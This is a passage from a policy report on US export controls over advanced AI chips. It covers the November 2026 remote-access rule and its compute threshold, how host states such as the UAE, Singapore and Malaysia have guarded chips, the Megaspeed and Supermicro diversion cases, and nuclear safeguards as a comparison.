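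In January 2026, BIS also made companies in China responsible for some checks. It stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell Chinese buyers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and began to consider them case by case. Among other conditions, an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their capabilities, and the recipient must check its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

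BIS can verify the laboratory tests far more easily than the customer checks. If it doubts a laboratory's result, it can have another laboratory repeat the test. The customer checks take place inside a Chinese company, and American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so there may be little evidence on how well the checks work. The conditions may still matter elsewhere, because the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), suggests that companies treat them as a guide to what the government will expect of data center projects abroad.

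### The rule of November 2026

For years BIS did not count renting out a chip as exporting it. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia without anyone needing a license for the rental.

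The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap by regulating the chips rather than redefining rental as export. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad, or to use them there in a new way, if the data center will give a restricted customer a "significant volume" of compute. A restricted customer is a company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case. In the same rule, BIS requires licenses for chips going to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion, and threatens to penalize states that tolerate evasion.

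Suppose the American operator near Riyadh orders 10,000 H100s from an American supplier. The supplier needs a license under this part of the rule if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the data center will provide that much compute to restricted customers. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts, so the supplier can't protect itself by not asking who will use the chips. If it asks, receives a plausible lie and doesn't overlook any warning signs, it probably doesn't have knowledge and doesn't need a license.

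The operator may need a license later even if the original sale was lawful. US export law treats a change in an item's use abroad as a transfer, even if the item never moves. An operator that started with no restricted customers and then signed a large contract with a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, would need a license before providing the service. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale, such as one that bought the chips second-hand.

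The same duty could arise if an existing customer were taken over. If a Chinese group bought the Canadian developer, the developer's ultimate parent would be in China, and the operator would need a license to keep serving it at the same scale. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. A check at the start of a contract would not reveal a later takeover, so the operator has to keep checking who owns its customers.

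Colocation makes it less clear who has to apply. The rule's preamble lists the data center's owner, its operator, "or other party making the transfer". If one company runs the building and another owns the chips and rents them to a Chinese company, the chip owner is the more sensible party to make responsible because it knows the customer.

### How many chips does it take?

A data center exceeds the threshold when it provides more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

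989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

About 760 H100s are therefore enough to exceed the threshold. Using 8-bit numbers makes no difference, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of those are enough. The 10,000 H100s near Riyadh are 13 times the threshold.

This threshold is low compared with those in AI safety law. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 380 days to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act's extra duties begin, and more than ten years to perform 10^26. TPP also measures the chips' speed, not how long a customer uses them or how much computation they perform. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. That is partly intentional, since BIS wants to stop restricted companies from running advanced models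 as well as training them.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer over several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. But a customer could still stay under the threshold by splitting its order among unconnected operators, for instance by renting 700 H100s from each. Splitting one training run this way would be slow and difficult, but inference is much easier to split because separate copies of a finished model can answer separate questions.

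It may also be unclear whether different customers' chips count together, because the preamble refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their chips were added together, and a cautious operator would add them.

The operator also has to know where its chips came from and what products they are part of. American controls often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here, so a covered American chip remains covered inside a server made in Taiwan.

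### Existing customers and recommender systems

Operators that already provided this much compute to restricted customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". For an operator that plans to expand, losing access to the next generation of American chips could be a worse penalty than a fine, but it would matter less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

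The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show on a shopping site or social network. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is the only part of the license requirement for operators that depends on what the customer does with the chips, and it could be hard to apply. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs recommender systems and also trains large language models. If it rented 5,000 chips and declared that it would use them all for recommendations, the operator would have to judge whether that was true.

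The classifiers that Rahman, Tajdari and others tested would not settle this, because developers also train recommender systems. A declaration might be the best evidence an operator has, unless ByteDance lets somebody inspect the software.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. Stopping a Chinese company from buying American chips does little to keep it from training advanced models on them if it can still rent them. Chinese companies were already renting them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips remotely through a data center in Indonesia. If these had the B200's TPP, they amounted to about seven times the new threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained language models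 in Southeast Asian data centers.

BIS has not published an estimate of how much compute China obtains in this way. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Even the low figure is almost 900 times the threshold. If the estimate is roughly right, the gap was large enough to undermine the controls on buying chips. China could not easily replace that capacity by renting below the threshold, because it would need hundreds of separate data centers willing to serve it.

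Companies have some reason to complain about how BIS made the change. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS imposed the rule without notice and comment, using its powers under a 2018 law. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force. Morrison Foerster also criticizes the rule's "contestable assertions" about the legality of data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. An operator that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably feel misled if BIS now suggested that its old contracts were unlawful. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for comments.

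BIS may not know its own rule well. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to decide what "knowledge" and "linked" mean in actual cases.

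American policy toward China is also inconsistent, or at least looks so to operators. The government reopened a route for selling H200s to China in the same month that Congress was debating limits on remote access. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the technology and security think tank IST, says this combination sends "mixed signals". Licensing both sales and rentals case by case could make the policy more coherent, depending on which licenses BIS grants.

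Enforcement is probably the more serious difficulty. US export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. If H100s cost $30,000 each, the 10,000 chips near Riyadh are worth $300 million, and the maximum fine might be $600 million. That would deter an operator who stood to make $20 million by staying silent if the chance of discovery exceeded one in thirty. With the $100 million fine in the earlier example, the chance would have to exceed one in five. But it is unclear how BIS would value a transaction in which an operator changed customers and nobody bought a chip.

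Even one in thirty may be too high an estimate for a well-hidden customer. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that BIS had quite limited enforcement capability. Without a baseline of where the data centers and chips are, he added, checking them all is like looking for a needle in a haystack. The new rule requires operators to examine their customers, but it does not by itself give BIS that baseline.

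### What Congress may add

Two bills could put more of this into statute. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026. It would give BIS direct authority over remote access, so the agency would not have to rely on controlling the movement of chips. This could matter for data centers inside the United States, because the November rule concerns overseas data centers and does not obviously cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) advises companies to expect more customer verification and to document individual transactions.

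The Senate had not passed its own version, S. 3519, by early December. However, the AI Overwatch Act contains language on remote access backed by Senator David McCormick, a sponsor of S. 3519. The act would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that congressional leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bills have a good chance of becoming law.

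The package also includes the Chip Security Act, which could help with the missing baseline. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism that shows whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. The mechanism could be technical, such as a check on the chip's location, or a periodic audit at the data center. The department would also have to require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

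Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. This criticism of the wording is fair, but the department could still require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules. Rehman also warns that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia announced at the end of November that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits, as Faisal reports. This makes Nvidia another intermediary. It has power over operators that want its next chips, but it also earns money from every chip they buy.

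### Europe, Britain and China

EU and British law put few comparable duties on operators. The EU AI Act mainly binds the companies that supply AI systems and models or use them in their work. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training reaches 10^25 operations, but the data center does not have to confirm the figure. The EU's NIS2 directive binds cloud companies and data centers, but it concerns securing their systems and reporting incidents. Britain has had similar rules for cloud services since 2018, and a bill the government introduced in November 2025 would extend them to large data centers. Neither regime requires operators to find out which customers are training large models.

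China requires more customer identification. Under its Cybersecurity Law, companies that run networks must verify users' real identities for many services, keep network logs for at least six months and assist the police and security agencies. The law is meant to help the state trace people and what they publish, and it sets no compute threshold. A Chinese operator might already hold much of the information a know-your-customer rule would require, but a foreign regulator would need Chinese cooperation to see it.

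### Who gets the compute, and what do they do with it?

The American rules and proposals differ in how much they ask an operator to learn about the customer's work.

| Measure | Status | What must be established about the customer | What must be established about its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identification rule, 2024 | Proposed | Identity of each foreign customer | Whether it is training a large model that could assist cyberattacks |
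| SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Identity and means of payment | Business purpose and whether it intends to train a covered model |
| Rule on chips for China, January 2026 | In force | Whether remote users are authorized | Little beyond compliance with the license |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Whether it is a commercial recommender system |

The two measures that would have required operators to find out the most about a customer's work never took effect. This may be partly accidental, since a veto and a change of president played a large part. But operators can also establish ownership and chip counts much more easily than a model's purpose, and a rule based on them leaves operators less to interpret.

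The rule is simple, but it doesn't match danger well. BIS justifies the November rule by what restricted companies might do with the compute, such as developing weapons or conducting cyber-espionage, and uses the location of a company's headquarters as a proxy for that risk. A Chinese company that uses 1,000 H100s to forecast the weather has to be covered by a license. If the Canadian developer trained a model that could help design a pathogen, its operator would not need a license under this rule, however many chips the developer used.

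Licenses could narrow the difference. Because BIS decides each application separately, it could grant one on condition that the customer trains no model above a certain size, or that the operator reports how busy the chips are. Such a condition would bind only operators that need a license, so it could not replace a general safety rule. The November rule's most useful effect for the British regulator is to give the operator near Riyadh a strong reason to know who owns its customers and how many chips each one rents, although the operator still has no duty to give Britain that information.

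## How well have host states guarded the AI chips on their soil?

Few governments have yet asked a host state to enforce a rule on AI safety, so the best evidence on how hosts behave comes from export controls. For several years the United States has needed other governments' help to prevent diversion, meaning the movement of advanced chips to a user or place that American law does not allow, usually in China. Preventing diversion requires less of a host than enforcing a safety rule would, because the host has to know where the chips are and who uses them, but not what anyone trains on them.

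The United States has trusted the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and to a lesser degree Saudi Arabia, with large numbers of chips in return for promises. It has pressured Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries by restricting their supply of chips and threatening further penalties.

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, would build the campus, and American companies would help run it. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. For the next year the chips still needed American licenses. In November 2025, for instance,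 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42.

BIS went much further on July 10, 2026, with a Federal Register rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule still requires a license to send advanced chips to most buyers in the UAE, but makes large exceptions.

| Recipient in the UAE | Can it get advanced chips without a license? | Limits |
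|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
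| Other companies | No | May ask BIS for approval |

G42 and Core42 also have to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approved status. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. If the two companies moved their headquarters to the United States, US law could apply to them under the nationality principle, and BIS would depend less heavily on the Emirati government. But the same people might still own the companies and run the data centers.

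The exceptions cover who may receive chips, but separate American controls on particular users and uses still apply. G42 can import 10,000 H100s without a license, but under the November 2026 rule it would need one before renting 1,000 of them to Alibaba. BIS could once have asked about such customers when it considered the shipment. Now it has to trust G42 to recognize when a rental needs a license. BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year across all kinds of goods, and estimates the paperwork savings at $950.

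The UAE's promises in return are harder to establish. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE had committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The July 2026 rule describes the UAE as committed to effective export controls and as a regional leader in them. It sets no number of inspections and does not require the UAE to keep a register of chips, so there is no published standard that the UAE could clearly fail to meet.

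BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods. Such officers carry out end-use checks, in which they visit a buyer to see whether it is keeping the goods where it said it would and using them as declared.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has a more cautious version of the same deal. It signed a strategic partnership on AI with the United States during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. The Commerce Department then approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, on condition that Humain meet security and reporting requirements. A Chinese company would exceed the November 2026 threshold by renting about one-hundredth as many of Nvidia's slightly older B200s.

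Saudi Arabia got no exemption like the UAE's in the July 2026 rule and remained in a group of countries for which BIS continued to enforce its license requirement. The Saudi arrangement is slower for buyers but leaves BIS with more control. If Humain failed to file its reports, BIS could refuse the next license, but to stop chips from reaching G42, it would have to withdraw an approval already granted.

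### Licenses and threats for five countries

The November 2026 rule that requires operators to examine their customers also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

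According to Morrison Foerster, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement if whoever sends the chips reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian company would need. Over time, this will probably give American operators more of the region's chips, and BIS can enforce its rules against those operators without the host state's help.

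BIS also threatens the host states. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions, further license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. It may blacklist the companies and people involved. The threat is serious for Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

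A state that investigates diversion, however, also produces evidence that diversion happens there. Singapore had charged five people and four companies in a case about servers before BIS issued the rule, but BIS still put Singapore on the list. BIS may have considered only how many chips were at risk of passing through each country, not how hard its police were working. But if prosecutions don't count in a host's favor, other governments have less reason to investigate.

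### Singapore

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) restates that policy, adding that companies should take such controls into account and must not use fraud to get around them. Singapore's police therefore investigate whether buyers lied about the servers. Reselling chips to China may not be a crime in Singapore, but falsely telling an American manufacturer that the chips will stay in Malaysia could be fraud.

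The British regulator in the earlier example could expect a similar answer if the Canadian developer's chips were in Singapore. The police would probably not act on a failure to report a training run to Britain, but they might if the developer had deceived the operator about its identity.

Singapore's main case began in February 2025, when the police started investigating 22 people and companies. On February 27, they charged three men with fraud by false representation. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the case involved an estimated US$390 million. According to Chua (2026) in *Nvidia chips case*, preliminary investigations showed that servers from the American companies Dell and Supermicro went to firms in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

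More charges followed slowly. On April 2, 2026, prosecutors charged the chief financial officer of Aperia International with conspiring to deceive Dell between November 2023 and February 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). In July they charged four companies, and by then authorities had seized or frozen more than S$56 million in assets (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). On November 13 a fifth person, a company director, received 41 charges over 917 servers that AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) calls "tainted". If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's large AI servers usually do, those charges concern about 7,300 chips.

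These are all still allegations, though they show that Singapore is willing to prosecute fraud offenses that carry up to 20 years in prison. But the police began investigating only after the alleged deception of Dell had gone on for more than a year, and they have struggled to learn where the servers ended up.

### Two governments and one company

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, a local cloud company, shows how poorly a regulator and a host state can share information. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and that American officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

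The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025, over suspected false declarations about servers. In May the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On June 24, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country first learned of US interest in the company through this check. By then, the two governments had been investigating the company separately for about four months.

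The ministry called the check voluntary, and BIS officers have no right to enter buildings in Singapore. BIS can still pressure a company that refuses by placing it on a public list of buyers it cannot verify, which makes American exporters wary of them.

After the check, Singapore's police needed help from the United States to find out whether the servers, which had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, had then gone somewhere else. They could not tell from the declarations companies had made in Singapore, so they sought records from the American supplier Supermicro and from authorities in the countries where the servers had gone. Supermicro cooperated only to a limited degree. Singapore asked the American authorities for assistance on July 7, 2025, and repeatedly from September, but says it received little help.

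This may be partly because American prosecutors had their own Supermicro investigation to protect. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a firm in Southeast Asia. They did not charge Supermicro itself. But a host can't verify where a server went if the regulator and the manufacturer withhold the relevant records.

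In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offenses over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

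The US Justice Department is still conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but BIS has already added the company and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. The listing, made on November 23, 2026, in effect stops them from buying advanced American chips without a license. BIS cited the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), so it did not have to prove that any chips had gone to China. This makes listing much faster than prosecution, though it still came 17 months after officers had visited the company.

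### Malaysia

Many of these servers went to Malaysia. Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone could misuse the chips.

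Accounts differ on how many shipments Malaysia's directive covers. According to *The Star*, all exports need a permit. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* describes a narrower duty to notify, which applies when the exporter knows or believes that the chips may go to a restricted use. The legal basis points toward the narrower reading, because the directive relies on a clause about unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Under that reading, an exporter who believed that a Chinese buyer wanted the chips for a shopping app could argue that it had no duty to notify.

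The rule also covers only chips that move. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center in the state of Johor (cited in Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). If that is correct, the chips may never have left Malaysia. On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and could not see what law would apply if the company bought the chips for its own use in data centers (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

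An earlier case exposed the same gap. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives full of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take the results home. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, three times the threshold that BIS set more than a year later. A customs officer enforcing the permit rule would not have detected this, because the chips stayed in place.

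Johari's position changed within a week. By November 18, after BIS released its new rule, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, and Johari had told data center operators to comply with the American restrictions. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally and wanted to see the shipping manifests first. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot simply accuse." On November 24, the day after the Entity List additions, the ministry announced that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies.

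American pressure probably caused much of this shift, but newspapers around the world were also writing about Megaspeed at the time. Malaysia might have moved more slowly if BIS had issued the same rule in a month with less press coverage.

So far, Malaysia has advised operators but has not changed their legal obligations. An operator that ignores the advice would face a greater risk of penalties from BIS than from the Malaysian courts. Malaysia is considering a law that could matter more in the long run. It would require anyone planning a data center to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips, which would give Malaysia much of the baseline information that BIS has lacked.

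### How many chips go missing?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one of the most careful public estimates of AI chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They concluded that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports.

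The Singapore case gives a sense of how much smuggling the authorities may be catching. If the whole US$390 million had gone to chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought 13,000. That is less than a tenth of the median estimate for 2024 alone, although the alleged fraud against Dell lasted 15 months. Spread evenly over that period, it would come to about 10,400 chips a year, close to the low estimate for all smuggling into China. The true total was therefore probably higher than that estimate, unless many of the suspect servers never reached China.

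Renting may be a larger problem than smuggling. The Institute for Progress put China's remote access at about 1 million H100s, seven times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for smuggled chips. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a total at a single date and the second is a year's flow of chips of various kinds. But if they are even roughly right, a host that stopped all smuggling through its ports would still miss most of the compute that Chinese companies were getting.

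The United States has had very few people to check on hosts. Grunewald and Fist wrote that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and that BIS had around a dozen such officers worldwide. *The Business Times* counts 55 data centers operating in Malaysia, out of 117 approved projects. An officer who checked one a week would need more than a year to visit the operating sites in Malaysia alone.

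An inspection may also miss smuggling. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out dummy servers for inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector can't detect this by counting boxes and reading labels, and has to switch the machines on or test the chips inside.

### What can the cases prove?

The number of court cases is a poor measure of how well a host state guards its chips, because undetected diversion produces no cases. If smugglers take 10,000 chips through one country, whose police find half of them, and 50,000 through another, whose police find 5%, the first country will report 5,000 diverted chips and the second 2,500. The second will look safer, even though its police missed almost ten times as many chips.

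This makes it hard to compare the five listed countries with the UAE. Singapore has the longest public record of charges, which could mean that it has a serious problem, an active police force, or both. The UAE has no comparable public cases, which could mean that its controls work or that nobody has looked hard enough. Malaysia's statement that it had received no evidence of illegal re-exports is ambiguous in the same way, since its government did not yet require data centers to disclose how many chips they had.

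Checks at randomly chosen sites would be more informative than prosecutions, because they don't depend on somebody already being suspicious. Suppose chips are missing from five of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers. An officer who visited 11 at random, and could tell a real server from a dummy, would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. Several rounds of such checks without a finding would be real evidence that large-scale diversion was uncommon. BIS mostly chooses its checks by risk, which makes sense for catching smugglers, but BIS learns little about everyone else that way.

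Singapore and Malaysia both acted under their own laws. Where those laws did not cover what the United States objected to, the two governments did little until the pressure grew. Singapore's police also needed information that only foreigners had. Even an honest host can therefore fail to guard the chips, either because its laws have gaps or because it lacks information.

### Was it wise to trust the UAE?

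Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the UAE deal significantly relaxed export controls and that it is unclear what the United States received in return. Some American lawmakers have worried for years about G42's former ties to China. The company used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, but said in 2024 that it had given up both.

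The UAE also has a conflict of interest in policing G42. Its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs both G42 and MGX, so Emirati officials who suspected G42 of diverting chips would be investigating one of the most powerful people in their own government. BIS can hardly count on either the state or the company to report the other, even though they are formally separate.

Some critics have the same doubt about the American side. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company in which President Trump's family has a stake. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The timing makes it harder for outsiders to trust BIS's favorable judgment of the UAE, though it does not prove that the investment influenced the rules.

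Defenders of the deal reply that chips in large data centers are easy to track. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that advanced chips come in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so nobody could smuggle them in a briefcase, as people seem to imagine, and an inspector can go and count them. Sacks and others have also warned that China's Huawei will supply the Gulf if the United States refuses to, and that American officials will then have no influence over how anyone uses the machines.

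The counting argument is good but limited. A two-ton rack is much harder to hide than the smaller servers in the Singapore case, and a few giant sites are easier to inspect than dozens of small ones. But dummy servers could fool a careless count, and even an accurate count would not reveal that a customer in Shanghai was using the chips remotely. The Huawei argument may be weaker now than it was in the Gulf's early negotiations, because G42 has committed to a campus that depends on American chips and partners, and changing course would be expensive.

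The UAE's dependence on US chips may be the best safeguard in the arrangement. The UAE will want each new generation for its campus, so it has a lot to lose if Washington catches it cheating. The expiry date on G42's approval also helps, because the company has to keep BIS satisfied at least until April 2027. The open-ended approval for government agencies is the weaker part of the arrangement. It includes the armed forces, whose sites would be especially hard for a foreign inspector to enter.

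### When the host cannot protect the building

Even a host that wants to guard its chips may be unable to. The UAE was an American partner with modern air defenses and strong reasons to protect the data centers on its soil. In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, drones struck two of Amazon's data centers there, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

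An attack of this kind can disrupt oversight as well as service. When customers hurriedly move their work to other countries, the operator's records of who used which chips no longer cover all of that work, and the new host may have weaker rules. If an operator reports that a fire destroyed 2,000 chips, an inspector needs to see the remains to check that the operator did not sell the chips instead. But inspectors are unlikely to get into the country while missile strikes continue.

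The UAE has since revised its plan for the Abu Dhabi campus. At full size, a 5-gigawatt campus could hold a few million chips, each drawing more than a kilowatt, and a regulator could watch all of them with one resident team. It would also be an obvious target for attack. Spreading the chips over many smaller sites would limit the damage from a single attack, but an export control officer would have many more buildings to visit.

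## How do nuclear safeguards divide the work between the state and the inspector?

The United States asked Singapore and Malaysia to guard AI chips without first agreeing with them on who would keep count. Governments settled that question for nuclear material more than 50 years ago. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, check that they kept the promise. These checks, known as safeguards, start from each state's own accounts of its uranium and plutonium, which IAEA inspectors then verify.

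The standard terms for safeguards agreements are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. According to an IAEA article on national systems, the committee that drafted the terms wanted an organization in each state to do as much of the preparatory work as possible. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025. Nearly all of those agreements follow INFCIRC/153.

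### Who counts and who checks?

INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run a "system of accounting for and control of" nuclear material. Nuclear plant operators weigh and sample the material, and a government authority usually collects their figures and reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna.

The IAEA must "make full use" of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication, but it must also verify the state's findings with its own measurements. These requirements are in tension, because each container an inspector reweighs repeats some of the state's work, but an inspector who reweighed none would be relying entirely on the state's measurements.

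How much of the state's work the inspectors repeat depends partly on how good the state's system is. The IAEA considers whether reports arrive on time, whether they agree with its own measurements, and how independent the plant operators are of the state's accounting system. Independence matters because many governments own their nuclear plants, so the officials checking the figures may work for the same ministry as the people who produced them. States can expect fewer inspections if they set up a prompt, accurate and independent authority, so they have a reason to do it.

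The state keeps considerable power over the inspectors. It normally gets 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors. On routine visits, inspectors can only look at the records and go to agreed "strategic points". The state can also reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which seriously affected inspections at its enrichment plants, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

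If inspectors need to look elsewhere, the IAEA can request a special inspection, but it has to consult the state and normally needs its consent. The IAEA has no police and cannot fine anyone, but if a state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can call on it to cooperate without delay. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the Board can also report it to the UN Security Council, as a U.S. Department of Energy (2021) booklet explains.

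### From the blueprints to the cameras

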